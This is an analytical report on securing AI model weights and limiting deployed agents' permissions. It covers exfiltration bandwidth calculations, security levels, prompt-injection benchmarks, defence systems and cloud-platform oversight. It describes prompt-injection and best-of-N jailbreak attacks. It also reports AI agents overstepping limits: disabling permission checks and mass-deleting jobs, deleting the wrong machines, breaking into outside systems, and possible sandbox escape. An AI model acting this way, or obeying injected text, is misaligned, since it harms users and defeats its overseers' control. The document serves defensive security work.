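Narrow interfaces work well for routine tests but badly for open-ended research. A researcher who is allowed to run any program on the computers that hold the weights can write one that disguises the weights as results. Capping the size of the results would help, but people who study a model's inner workings often need large amounts of data.

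Machines must be kept separate in the same way, and any change an engineer makes to the network can break that separation. Anthropic's April 2026 risk update on Mythos Preview describes automatic tests of new infrastructure code, which check that machines can't send each other traffic when they shouldn't be able to.

Someone with write access could replace the weights instead of stealing them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) reports on a prototype that checks whether the model's outputs come from a specific set of weights. While building it, Anthropic began signing all its internal token traffic (the stream of word fragments that models read and write), which has so far exposed one harmless fault. Checks like these could reveal that someone had swapped the weights after training, but not that a hidden behaviour had been planted during training, since the approved weights would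 already contain it.

### Logs of who read what

Stealing model weights leaves the original file in place. The trade publication SecurityWeek pointed out in 2024 that a skilled attacker could copy the weights and leave without anyone knowing. The developer is most likely to notice the theft from a record of which account read the file, from which machine, and where the data went. Anthropic collects its logs centrally and uses software to look for unusual patterns, but logs prevent a theft only if someone reacts before the copy is complete.

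Logs also have to cover everyone. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes an employee whose AI use the company did not log. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computer cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent started other agents with permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Staff found out because the jobs were gone. Anthropic thinks the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. If the agent had copied files instead, it would have left no damage for staff to notice.

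Anthropic wants central records of all its critical AI development by 1 January 2027, and wants to use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people and models.

### How tight a limit on outgoing traffic has to be

Weights are a large file, and a developer can take advantage of this by limiting how fast data leaves the computers that hold them. If the file has S bytes and the connection carries r bits per second, the time needed to copy it is:

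T = 8S / r

For a model of one trillion parameters at one byte each, S is 1 TB.

| Outgoing rate | Time to copy 1 TB |
|---|---|
| 10 Gbit/s | 13 minutes |
| 32 Mbit/s | 2.9 days |
| 1 Mbit/s | 93 days |

A low bandwidth limit makes the other measures more effective. In the hour before a stolen login expires, a thief could copy 4.5 TB at 10 Gbit/s, which is more than four complete copies of a 1 TB set of weights. At 1 Mbit/s, the thief would get 450 MB, or 0.045% of one copy. A complete copy would take more than 2,200 such hours, and each one would give the developer another chance to notice the theft.

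A cap on total outbound traffic is hard to set low enough to prevent theft, because a busy service has to send out a lot of data. If the service produces a million tokens a second at four bytes each, its ordinary answers amount to 32 Mbit/s, or 1 TB every 2.9 days, and the cap has to be higher than that. If the developer set it at 64 Mbit/s to allow for busy periods, a thief could use the spare half to copy 1 TB of weights in under three days.

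The developer should therefore limit each server separately. Suppose 1,000 servers share the work equally, each normally sending 32 kbit/s, and the developer caps each one at twice that rate. A thief who controlled one server would need about eight years to copy the file through its spare capacity. But if all the servers run the same software, a flaw that lets the thief into one may let him into all 1,000, and copying the file would again take only 2.9 days.

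Restricting where the servers that hold the weights can send data helps with this. An operator can allow them to send data only to a gateway, a program that passes answers to users and limits how fast each account receives them. An account that receives 100 tokens a second gets 400 bytes a second, and would need 79 years to receive 1 TB. With 3,500 accounts, about as many as Alibaba used at the peak of its distillation campaign, a thief who could hide pieces of the weights in the model's answers would need just over eight days. Those accounts would also receive more than a third of the service's entire output, which the operator should notice.

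A thief can shorten all these times by rounding each parameter to half a byte, which halves the file but usually loses some quality. A thief could also exploit legitimate transfers, because the developer has to move whole files at high speed when it sends a new version to another data centre. The developer can restrict those transfers to named machines and require a second person to approve each one. Limits on network traffic don't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a disk, since a 1 TB drive fits in a pocket.

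Where the limit operates also matters. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that Anthropic sets its traffic limits in the network, whereas RAND's fourth security level requires them in hardware. An attacker who takes over a network administrator's account may be able to raise a limit set in software, but would find it much harder to remotely change one built into a physical device.

### RAND's five security levels

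Most discussions of weight security use a scale from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. The security firm Irregular, whose chief executive was a co-author, summarises the method in a piece of the same title. The researchers identified 38 ways to attack weights and estimated how feasible each would be for different classes of attackers. They then defined five security levels, roughly as follows.

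| Security level | Strongest attackers the system should usually stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional criminals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking organisations in their standard operations |
| SL5 | The best of those organisations when the target is a top priority |

SL4 and SL5 differ in how much a state wants a particular model's weights, as well as in how skilled the state is. An agency that would give up after a month on an ordinary target might spend years and bribe employees to get the weights of a leading model. Security that was adequate for a developer's earlier models could therefore be inadequate for a new one that a foreign government wants more.

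A security level describes which attackers a system should withstand, but someone still has to work out which controls the system needs. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a first attempt to turn the top level into requirements for AI data centres.

### Where the developers stand

In May 2025, Anthropic introduced limits on outgoing traffic, two-person authorisation and controls on employees' devices as part of ASL-3, its security standard for more dangerous models. The standard aims to protect weights from most non-state attackers. In February 2026, Anthropic listed ten notable controls, including those described above. It excluded three groups of attackers from the standard's scope: state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, about ten non-state groups with state-level resources, and insiders who are sophisticated or have lasting access to systems that process weights.

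By August, according to the blog's review, Anthropic was saying that no frontier developer could reliably stop those states and insiders. It had also redacted caveats on six of its ten controls without saying which six. Keeping weaknesses from attackers is reasonable, but it also leaves outsiders unable to tell how well the controls work.

*Closing the AI Security Gap* rates the leading companies at roughly SL3. That rating may be too high for their protection against insiders. SL3 should stop insiders, but Anthropic's definition of "sophisticated insiders" includes anyone who can request temporary access to systems that process weights, so an ordinary engineer could qualify without any special skill at deception.

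The essay cites several mistakes at Anthropic in spring 2026 as evidence of a low security baseline. The company exposed information about Mythos Preview through a misconfigured website system, accidentally published the source code of its coding tool, and lost control of some access to Mythos Preview through a contractor. None of these mistakes exposed weights, and the systems involved may have been much less protected than the weights. But Anthropic reported in April that it had found errors in its processes, including those for security, and that the same standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable models.

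Critics also dispute whether Anthropic meets the standard it chose. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* points out that an earlier version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy promised protection against corporate espionage teams. Amazon, Google and Microsoft could have such teams, and they also host Anthropic's models. The promise could be read narrowly, as requiring Anthropic to stop a cloud technician who has physical access to the machines but no permission to read the weights, or broadly, as requiring it to stop the cloud company's management, which would be far harder.

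OpenAI tightened its controls before releasing GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August, it said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists isolated testing environments, restricted network and tool access, stronger protection and encryption of weights, and more monitoring. OpenAI also paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. When it released the model in September, OpenAI reported stricter isolation and encrypted checkpoints for Astra and similar models.

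The pause is the most convincing of these measures, because OpenAI had to give something up. The others are hard to judge from outside, because OpenAI did not disclose how many people have read access, any traffic limit, or the class of attacker the measures should stop. It also announced the strengthened controls only after its tests suggested the model might be dangerous, so an earlier intruder could have faced weaker ones.

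Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's scale. Its February 2025 version recommended security of about SL2 for models that could substantially help with severe cyberattacks or mass-casualty weapons, and about SL4 for a model that could fully automate AI research. The SL2 recommendation for models that could help with cyberattacks is one level below the security that *Closing the AI Security Gap* estimates the leading companies already have.

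Published policies are weak evidence of what companies do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria for managing risk, including measures to prevent model theft. Anthropic's policy scored highest at 34%, and the median was 18%. The scores cover much more than security, and the researchers caution that a company's practice may be better or worse than its documents suggest.

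### Anthropic's plans for isolation

Anthropic aims to complete most of a list of security improvements by 1 July 2027. In October 2026, it added physical security and the security of its computing platforms to the list because it is building more of its own data centres. Anthropic calls such targets public goals rather than hard commitments.

Isolating the model weights from outside networks is the hardest goal. An air-gapped computer has no connection to those networks, so a remote attacker has no route for sending the weights out. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) records that in May the company doubted whether isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October, it had built prototype environments to measure how much they would slow down its staff, and planned to run models in isolated environments soon. It had put less effort into the corresponding physical security.

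Servers that run finished models are easier to isolate than research systems, because they need only a narrow channel for requests and answers. Research involves new code, new data and many people, so isolation would interrupt it far more often. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recommends asking staff what rules they could work under. This is practical because researchers who find a secure system unbearable will look for ways around it.

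### What the EU Code of Practice requires

Developers can sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies to providers of the most advanced models, those with systemic risk. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, signatories must give their models and physical infrastructure adequate cybersecurity throughout a model's life to prevent theft and unauthorised release or access.

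What counts as "adequate" under the code depends largely on a Security Goal. According to the Dutch organisation ALLAI (2025), the measures a signatory needs depend on that goal and include reducing exploitable flaws, preventing unauthorised network access, protecting unreleased weights and guarding against insiders. This is more flexible than a fixed list, which would soon be out of date. But a goal that covers only weak attackers is easier to meet, so the code's effect depends partly on whether officials challenge unambitious goals.

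California's SB 53 creates a similar incentive. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of their own framework. Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation. A company that promises an exact traffic limit takes on more legal risk than one that promises "appropriate" security.

### Insiders, states and suppliers

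Protections against misuse, such as verifying customers and blocking distillation, can make stealing the weights more attractive to someone who still wants the model's abilities, as Anthropic acknowledged in August. Open-weight models reduce this incentive because an attacker who can wait a few months may get something similar for free, but a state that wants an immediate advantage has less reason to wait.

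Insiders with legitimate access remain hard to guard against because their normal work resembles the first steps of a theft. An engineer who maintains the serving software has to handle the weights, and she knows which transfers look normal. Two-person approval and traffic limits would make stealing the weights slower and riskier for her. The most effective measure is probably to redesign her job so that she can test changes on a less valuable model and rarely needs the real weights.

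The model can also be an insider. Anthropic said in April that it occasionally gave Mythos Preview relatively sensitive internal access. It also admitted that its sandboxes, the closed environments in which the model acts during training and testing, were sometimes configured badly enough for such a capable model to escape. Anthropic expected that an escape attempt by Mythos Preview would be "somewhat likely" to fail, which is weak assurance when the model is on the same network as its own weights.

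Unlike most criminals, states can chain together several flaws unknown to defenders, pressure an employee's family, or tamper with equipment before delivery. RAND's scale separates states from ordinary criminals because measures that stop an attacker with a stolen password may do little against a state.

Attackers can also gain access through suppliers. In April 2026, a few contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to get an API key and used it to reach several models, including Mythos Preview. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Mythos Preview was exposed for about two weeks, and that Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of hearing about it from an outsider. Anthropic's own monitoring had not found the contractors, but it could end their access because they had not obtained the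 weights. A supplier of the computers or software that handle the weights could do more lasting damage. As Anthropic adds computing capacity from more providers, it has to rely on companies whose security varies.

Attackers can also steal the knowledge needed to train an equivalent model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* identifies 44 ways to steal such knowledge, which is scattered across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. Some of it can be passed on in a short conversation, so limits that slow the theft of a terabyte of weights don't protect it.

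## Limiting what a deployed agent is allowed to do

Guarding a model's weights does not limit what an agent can do with the email, files and passwords its users give it. Suppose an office worker asks an assistant to summarise their inbox, and one email from a stranger contains an instruction to forward the worker's contract files to an outside address. Whether the files leave the company depends on how the model responds and on what its tools and credentials allow.

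### Why the model's restraint is not enough

The model receives the worker's request and the stranger's message as one text, and it can mistake the message for an instruction from its user. Training it to ignore every instruction in the material it reads would make it less useful. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that agents learn how to use a tool from its documentation, and that an agent summarising one issue in a tracker may sensibly decide to summarise another issue it depends on.

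Researchers often use AgentDojo to measure how vulnerable agents are to an attacker's instructions in the data they read. The benchmark simulates banking, travel, chat and office tasks, and some of the data contains such instructions. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. *Kairos* (2026) reports an average rate of 47.0% for an unprotected agent running on GPT-4.1. With two defences that only changed the prompt, the rates were 44.6% and 49.2%.

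Some models resist much better. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) measured attack success rates of 6.8% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.8% for Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection. But an attacker can send more than one email. If each had an independent 4.8% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 50 emails would succeed is 91%. Attempts against the same model are not independent, but an attacker can also learn from the failures.

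An agent can also do damage without any attacker, as when GPT-5.6 Sol deleted the wrong virtual machines in OpenAI's simulation. A rule enforced outside the model that allowed it to delete only the three named machines would have prevented this, whatever caused the mistake.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents had enough network access during a cybersecurity test to reach and break into Hugging Face's systems. Limiting their access to the test's own machines would have confined most of the harm to the test. In August, OpenAI moved towards this by restricting network and tool access.

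### Five ways to narrow access

A developer can start by limiting which tools the model sees. Summarising an inbox requires a tool that reads mail, but none that sends mail, deletes it or opens files. A model can select the tools from the user's request before the agent reads anything else. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) calculates that such a filter cut attack success on AgentDojo to 6.5% for a GPT-4o agent. The agent completed 69.7% of ordinary tasks, about as many as without the filter. *The Same Zero* (2026) tested the same filter on banking tasks with a DeepSeek model. No attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 25.0% of its tasks, so the filter's effect on task completion depends heavily on the model.

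If the worker wants the assistant to email the summary to her manager, the developer cannot hide the sending tool but can control when the assistant may call it, for example by allowing one email after the worker has seen the summary. Many developers would have to add such a check themselves. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited common software frameworks for building agents and found that they let developers choose an agent's tools but do not, by default, check whether each call is authorised.

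A rule about timing would still let the agent send its one email to the stranger. To prevent that, the checking program has to examine the call's arguments, such as the recipient, attachment or payment amount. Rules about arguments are easy to get wrong. *The Same Zero* describes a check that covered fields called "recipient" and "to", while AgentDojo's email tool used "recipients", "cc" and "bcc".

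Fixing the order of an agent's tool calls does not protect the arguments passed to them. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, tested an agent whose plan could not change once it had started reading messages. A homeowner asked it to give his daughter access to the house, using an ID from a recent message. An attacker had inserted text with a different ID into the message, so the agent followed its plan but gave access to the wrong person.

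The tool can also limit how much data it returns, for example by providing today's messages without attachments instead of the whole mailbox. A tricked agent can leak only what it has received, and reading fewer messages exposes it to fewer hostile instructions. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes limiting the total data an agent gathers over many calls as one of the main unsolved problems. A tool that returns 50 messages at a time does little to protect a mailbox of 10,000 if the agent may call it 200 times.

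Finally, the assistant may give a sub-agent a task such as reading long email threads. The sub-agent should be able to read those threads and do nothing else. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a system for coding agents that sets a ceiling on permissions before the agent sees any project files or tool results, so text the agent reads later cannot raise it. Sub-agents receive only permissions that fall within that ceiling.

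Agents can also get around their own limits by asking other agents for help. Ji and colleagues installed a web-search agent with malicious instructions alongside an agent that controlled a smart lock. The search agent had no permission to unlock the door, but the lock agent unlocked it when the search agent asked. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) argues that agents can influence each other indirectly too. If the inbox assistant can write to a shared notes file, and a second agent can read the notes and send email, the stranger's instruction may reach an agent able to carry it out, even though each agent's permissions would look harmless on their own.

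Add-ons create similar problems. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 68,312 skills, which are packages of instructions and code that teach an agent a new task. Almost 10% of them (6,590) did things the user's task did not permit or require. One skill for tracking working hours also sent its report to an outside Telegram account, along with details of the user's computer and the commands typed on it. Restricting such actions in a set of test cases made them 89% less frequent, and the skills still completed all the legitimate tasks.

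### What a short-lived read-only credential prevents

An assistant often gets a credential for the worker's whole account because this is easy to set up and works for any later task. The alternative is a credential that can only read mail and expires when the summary is done. The table assumes that the stranger's message has completely fooled the model.

| What the fooled assistant tries to do | Full-account credential | Read-only mail credential that expires after the task |
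|---|---|---|
| Forward the contract files | Succeeds | Fails |
| Delete mail or change account settings | Succeeds | Fails |
| Read new mail next week | Succeeds unless someone revokes access | Fails |
| Read private mail unrelated to the summary | Succeeds | Succeeds while the credential lasts, unless the tool limits what it returns |
| Write a misleading summary | Succeeds | Succeeds |

Permissions need to expire even if the system checks every call. *CreepScope* (2026) treats checking and expiry as separate properties, because a system can correctly authorise each call and still leave the agent with permissions after it has finished using them.

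The main remaining harm is a misleading summary. The stranger's message could lead the assistant to omit a fraud warning from the worker's bank, or to report that her manager has approved an invoice. She might then pay the invoice herself, using permissions the assistant was never given. No limit on tools can prevent this, since writing the summary is the assistant's job. Shi and colleagues say their system is not meant to stop attacks on an agent's text output, or attacks that stay within the task's permissions, such as persuading a shopping agent to prefer one valid product over another.

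The summary can at least link to the original messages so that the worker can check anything she plans to act on. The program that displays the summary should also not automatically load web addresses the assistant has written, because an address can contain private text, and loading it would send that text to whoever runs the website.

### Four systems for enforcing permissions

Progent, a system by Shi and colleagues, blocks any tool call that its rules don't allow. Each rule names a tool and the arguments it may take. For the inbox task, a language model would write the initial rules from the worker's request before reading any mail, perhaps allowing the assistant to read the 20 latest messages. The model can propose changes as the agent works. A solver, a program that checks logical formulas, then determines whether the new rules would allow any call that the old ones did not. If so,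 the change needs approval; otherwise, Progent applies it automatically. If the stranger's message led the model to propose permission to send mail, the solver would detect the expansion.

MiniScope, by Zhu and colleagues (2025), uses the permissions that online services already offer. According to *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), it chooses permissions that cover the agent's proposed plan and sends requests on the agent's behalf, so the agent never holds a reusable credential. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) describes how MiniScope chooses. It builds on OAuth, the standard by which a user gives one service limited access to an account on another. Broad OAuth permissions can include narrower ones, and MiniScope uses this structure in an optimisation program that selects a set of permissions with the lowest weight, based on weights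 assigned in advance. For the inbox task, permission to read mail would probably be enough. But the method cannot be more precise than the service's own permissions, and permission to send mail usually covers every recipient.

Ji and colleagues' SEAgent labels each tool by what it does, how sensitive its action is, and whether its results are private or come from an untrusted source. It uses a graph to record how information moves between users, agents and tools, and blocks paths that match its rules. One rule prevents an agent that has read untrusted outside data from taking moderately or highly sensitive actions. Another blocks email after the agent has read highly sensitive personal data. With suitable labels, either rule could stop the assistant from forwarding the files. Either could also stop it from emailing the summary to the manager when the worker asks, unless the worker or an administrator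 made an exception. SEAgent allows any action that no rule covers, the opposite of Progent's default, so a missing rule is more likely to let an attack through than to block legitimate work.

The newest of the four systems, *AgentCap* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, November 2026), gives the agent a signed token for each approved action. To make a bank payment, for example, the agent must first have permission to check the balance, and then gets a token that covers one payment and expires after 30 seconds. AgentCap also checks where important arguments came from. It would refuse to send the worker's files to an address that appeared only in the stranger's message, but could accept an address the worker had typed herself. A sub-agent can receive part of its parent's authority but never more than the parent has.

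AgentCap also gives each agent a trust score, which starts at 0.8 and falls by 30% after each refused or abnormal action. By default, an agent loses permission to change anything after two such actions and all access after three. This quickly contains an agent that keeps attempting forbidden actions, but it also means a hostile email could stop the assistant from finishing the summary by getting it to attempt three of them.

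### What the benchmark results show

The table gives results for Progent, SEAgent and AgentCap. Attack success is measured on AgentDojo. Task success is the share of ordinary tasks completed when there is no attack.

| System and test | Attack success, before and after | Task success, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Progent, GPT-4o | 39.9% to 1.0% | 81.4% to 68.0%, in Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's test |
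| SEAgent | 39.1% to 0% | 73.0% to 68.3%, on a different benchmark |
| AgentCap, GPT-4o | 45.6% to 5.1% | 81.4% to 78.4% |
| AgentCap, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% to 0% | Falls by 7.2 percentage points |

All three systems prevent most of the attacks, and the reductions are too large to be due to chance. Ranking the systems is harder because researchers tested them separately, and even the two unprotected GPT-4o agents had different attack success rates. The task success figure for Progent comes from a rival team, Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, who say that its model-written rules blocked legitimate calls with arguments the rules did not cover. Shi and colleagues report that Progent preserved task success in their own tests.

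The differences in task success are also small. AgentDojo has 97 ordinary tasks, and with AgentCap the GPT-4o agent completed about three fewer of them and the GPT-5.4 agent about seven fewer. Each result comes from a single run. On another benchmark, InjecAgent, AgentCap lowered the GPT-4o agent's task success by 11.7 percentage points and still let 8.6% of attacks succeed. AgentCap uses rules written by hand for each group of tasks, and a company would have to write such rules for its own tools.

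SEAgent's perfect security score is little guide to how often it wrongly blocks legitimate tasks, which Ji and colleagues measured on a separate set of tasks, API-Bank. SEAgent wrongly blocked none of the tasks that used one or two tools, and 5.1% of those that used three or more. That 5.1% was only two tasks, both of which tried to record health data or book an appointment after consulting Wikipedia, which the researchers had labelled untrusted. The rate could be much higher for office work, because an inbox is also untrusted and people often want an assistant to act on what it finds there.

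The fall in task success with Progent and AgentCap is only a rough measure of the harm from wrong denials, because an agent can sometimes finish a task another way after a denial.

A benchmark may also fail to count a successful attack. *NOMOS* (2026) tests a system that turns written policies into checks on tool calls. The benchmark recorded no successful attacks on its banking tasks, but attackers' instructions still diverted payments to people the user had paid before. In an office task, one of the tested agents carried out an attacker's deletions in nine test cases. In a travel task, an agent emailed the user's passport and card numbers to an address the user had named, and the written policy did not forbid this.

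AgentDojo also uses a fixed set of attacks. Zero successes in 949 attempts suggest a true rate below about 0.3% for attacks like these, but an attacker who knows the rules will look for something they do not cover. Some of the attacks that still worked against AgentCap with GPT-4o used an argument nobody had marked for checking, or data from a field nobody had labelled.

### Working out the right permissions

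These systems can reliably enforce a good policy, but a person or a program has to write it, often from only a short request.

"Summarise today's inbox" is a fairly clear request, but "Deal with my inbox" could mean answering messages, deleting advertisements, paying invoices or accepting meetings. A policy that allows all of these leaves many actions open to misuse through the stranger's message, while one that allows only reading makes the assistant nearly useless. Even a careful user may not know which permissions the task needs. Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent's plan is often incomplete when it receives its permissions, because it discovers what it needs as it works.

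Shi and colleagues give an example in which a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The tasks are to summarise recent emails and post the summary on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent needs new permissions because of something it read in an email. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to an attacker, which would also require a new permission. The solver can detect that both changes expand the agent's access, but it cannot determine which one the user wants.

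Checking where an argument came from helps in this example because the user named Alice's email as the source of the task. It works less well if she asks the assistant to reply to everyone who has sent her a question, because those addresses appear only in the inbox. If the policy accepts addresses from the sender field, the assistant can answer her customers, but it can also reply to the stranger. Limiting what the replies may contain would reduce the harm, but such a limit is much harder to write as a fixed rule.

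There may be no single smallest set of permissions for a task. Suppose the assistant could find unanswered questions either by reading every message from the past day or by searching the whole mailbox for question marks. Neither permission includes the other, so which one is less risky depends on what the mailbox contains. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* notes that MiniScope's optimiser settles such choices with its assigned costs, and that the MiniScope paper does not discuss whether the best answer is unique. *Incomparable Minima* also mentions a benchmark whose makers discarded cases where reviewers could not clearly tell which tool had more privilege. Benchmarks that do this leave out some of the hardest decisions.

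Progent's initial rules alone cut attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 2.5%, which Shi and colleagues attribute partly to the clear goals in many of the requests. Busy people often write vaguer requests, so results in an office may be worse than results on benchmarks.

### Official guidance and the cost of approvals

The US standards agency NIST, as quoted by Wu and colleagues, applies least privilege to processes acting on behalf of users as well as to the users themselves. That covers the inbox assistant, but it does not explain how to determine the minimum access for a vague request. The Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting agents to tools, gives more specific guidance. According to *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, its 2026 text recommends that agents start with minimal permissions and request more when they need them.

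This advice is sensible but leaves many details to developers. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao note that the protocol's November 2025 authorisation rules cover access to a tool server but do not standardise checks on the purpose of each call, the source of its arguments or dangerous combinations of permissions. Starting with few permissions also means somebody has to approve or refuse later requests for more.

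The user is the obvious person to ask because she knows what she meant, but each request interrupts work she had hoped to delegate. Progent reduces the number of requests by asking only about updates that expand the agent's permissions, which made up 6% of policy updates in Shi and colleagues' AgentDojo tests. If she gave her assistant 20 tasks a day and each led to five policy updates, she would get about six requests a day. If one request in 500 came from an attack, she would see a hostile one about every 83 days. By then, she would have approved hundreds of harmless requests and might well have stopped reading them.

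Shi and colleagues also tested Progent with every expansion approved automatically, to imitate a careless user. Attacks succeeded only 1.0% of the time, compared with 0% when a person reviewed the initial rules and each expansion. This is encouraging, but in the automatic test the rule-writing model must have resisted most of the attacks itself. If an attacker learned to fool that model too, careless approval would matter much more. The human reviewer's perfect result may also be hard to repeat in an office, where people are not expecting an attack.

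SEAgent lets the user permanently allow a pattern she has approved. This prevents repeated questions about a weekly report, but a hasty approval can leave a lasting gap in the rules. An exception that expired after a month, or covered only one recipient, would be safer. Zhou and Zhang describe other systems that ask the user only about calls her standing rules do not settle, or that choose plans requiring fewer approvals.

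A developer can also avoid some approvals by making the agent's actions easier to undo. The inbox assistant could save replies as drafts instead of sending them, and move advertisements to a folder instead of deleting them. The worker would then review each draft with its recipient and attachments, and learn more than she would from a request for permission to use the mail tool. She may still send a bad draft without reading it, but the assistant would no longer need permission to send anything.

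## When users reach the model through another company

A rule about an agent's tool calls works only if someone enforces it, and the model's developer often doesn't run the program that could do so. The developer can also lose other controls when a cloud platform resells the model to its own customers, a contractor uses it while helping to develop it, or an outside evaluator tests it for dangerous abilities. In each setting, security depends partly on who verifies the user, sees the prompts, runs the safeguards, chooses the version and can cut off access.

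### The three large clouds

Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud's Agent Platform and Microsoft Foundry give businesses access to models from several developers. All three sell Claude, which makes it useful for comparing them.

On Bedrock, Amazon's cloud company AWS handles the prompts. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, as of November 2026 AWS keeps all traffic to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days and uses automated classifiers to check it for abuse. AWS staff may read what they flag, but AWS does not share the traffic with Anthropic. For most OpenAI models, AWS keeps only the flagged traffic. According to AWS's *Data retention*, it keeps nothing from older Claude models such as Opus 4.8.

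Google's arrangement is similar. Google controls data handling and rate limits for the Claude models it manages, according to Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)*, and Google Cloud keeps prompts to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for up to 30 days.

Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* describes two hosting options, one on Microsoft's computers and one on Anthropic's. Anthropic operates the model in both, and Microsoft provides the endpoint, the address to which customers send their requests. For the models it sells directly, including OpenAI's, Microsoft itself analyses prompts for abuse.

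| | Amazon Bedrock | Google Cloud | Microsoft Foundry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who verifies the user | AWS holds the account; the customer picks its staff | Google holds the account; the customer picks its staff | Microsoft runs the login; the customer picks its staff |
| Who can see prompts | AWS, for Fable 5 and 5.1 and for flagged OpenAI traffic | Google, for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic for Claude; Microsoft for OpenAI models |
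| Who looks for misuse | AWS | Google | Anthropic for Claude; Microsoft for OpenAI models |
| Who chooses the version | The customer, from AWS's list | The customer, from Google's list | The customer, from a list that depends on the hosting option |
| Who can cut off access | AWS, including at Anthropic's request | Google | Microsoft or Anthropic |

The last row is partly an inference from who runs the accounts and the model. Some safeguards come with the model on every platform. For example, when Fable 5 launched on Bedrock, requests blocked by its classifiers went to Opus 4.8, as they did on Anthropic's own service.

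Customers can buy Fable 5 from AWS through two services, and their choice determines which company handles their prompts. AWS handles them on Bedrock, while Anthropic handles them on Claude Platform on AWS, which it operates (AWS, 2026).

### Contractors and evaluators

A contractor's staff often use the model on the developer's systems. The developer then chooses the model version and can record prompts and close the account, while the contractor decides whom to hire and who gets a login. The safeguards may be weaker than those for customers because the work can involve provoking bad answers on purpose. The Next Web has reported that Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off.

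When an outside evaluator tests a model, the developer picks the organisation and the version, and the evaluator vets its own staff. The version may have few or no safeguards. Hurel and colleagues note that companies signing the EU's Code of Practice commit to giving independent evaluators versions without mitigations where appropriate. The developer can log queries to its own servers but sees little of what the evaluator does with the answers. The developer can end access at any time, unless the evaluator runs the weights on its own hardware.

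### Identity checks made by someone else

Suppose a company builds legal software on Claude through a cloud platform, and 10,000 lawyers use it. The cloud provider knows the software company, the software company knows the law firms, and each firm knows its lawyers. Anthropic may know none of them. If someone steals one lawyer's login and asks for malware, the cloud provider sees a strange request from a reputable software company.

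Each of these checks can be sound and still give the developer little information about the risk. When Fable 5 launched on 9 June, AWS opened it to accounts gradually, depending on how they used Bedrock. This staged the release by selecting users, but past use of Bedrock is weak evidence that a customer is trustworthy, because a heavy user might be a reseller that shares its account with strangers.

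A developer can require separate vetting for its riskiest models. Bedrock offered Mythos 5 only to a small group of vetted customers, much as OpenAI's Trusted Access tiers require approval in addition to a contract. But the developer mostly vets organisations. The customer's cloud administrators decide which employees and programs can use the model, and Anthropic has to trust them to revoke access when people leave.

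Administrators also need to limit who can accept new terms. On Google Cloud, a customer must consent to a safety addendum once per project before using Fable 5, so one employee could accept it for everyone on the project. Google Cloud suggests applying least privilege to the permission to give that consent.

The US directive in June would have tested this chain of checks if Anthropic had tried to cut off only foreign nationals. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed controls to establish users' nationality. Only the 10,000 lawyers' employers would probably know their nationalities, so Anthropic would have had to collect that information through two other companies or cut off the software company altogether.

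### Misuse the developer cannot see

Some attacks look harmless one request at a time. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will work. If each variation had an independent 0.5% chance, at least one of 300 would succeed about 78% of the time. A monitor that analyses all 300 together can easily detect the attack, but a classifier that checks each request separately and keeps no record of it may flag nothing until one succeeds, and may miss that one too.

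Anthropic therefore began requiring platforms to retain data from Mythos-class models for 30 days, even for customers who otherwise had zero data retention. This lets a company search the data for patterns, but on Bedrock that company is now AWS rather than Anthropic. If an attacker sent 100 variations through Bedrock, 100 through Google Cloud and 100 through Anthropic's own service, no company would hold more than a third of the evidence.

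Companies could narrow this gap without exchanging prompts. The April 2026 version of the documentation allowed AWS to share classifier metrics with model developers. A sudden rise in blocked requests on several platforms would be a useful warning, although the figures would not show whether the same attacker was responsible.

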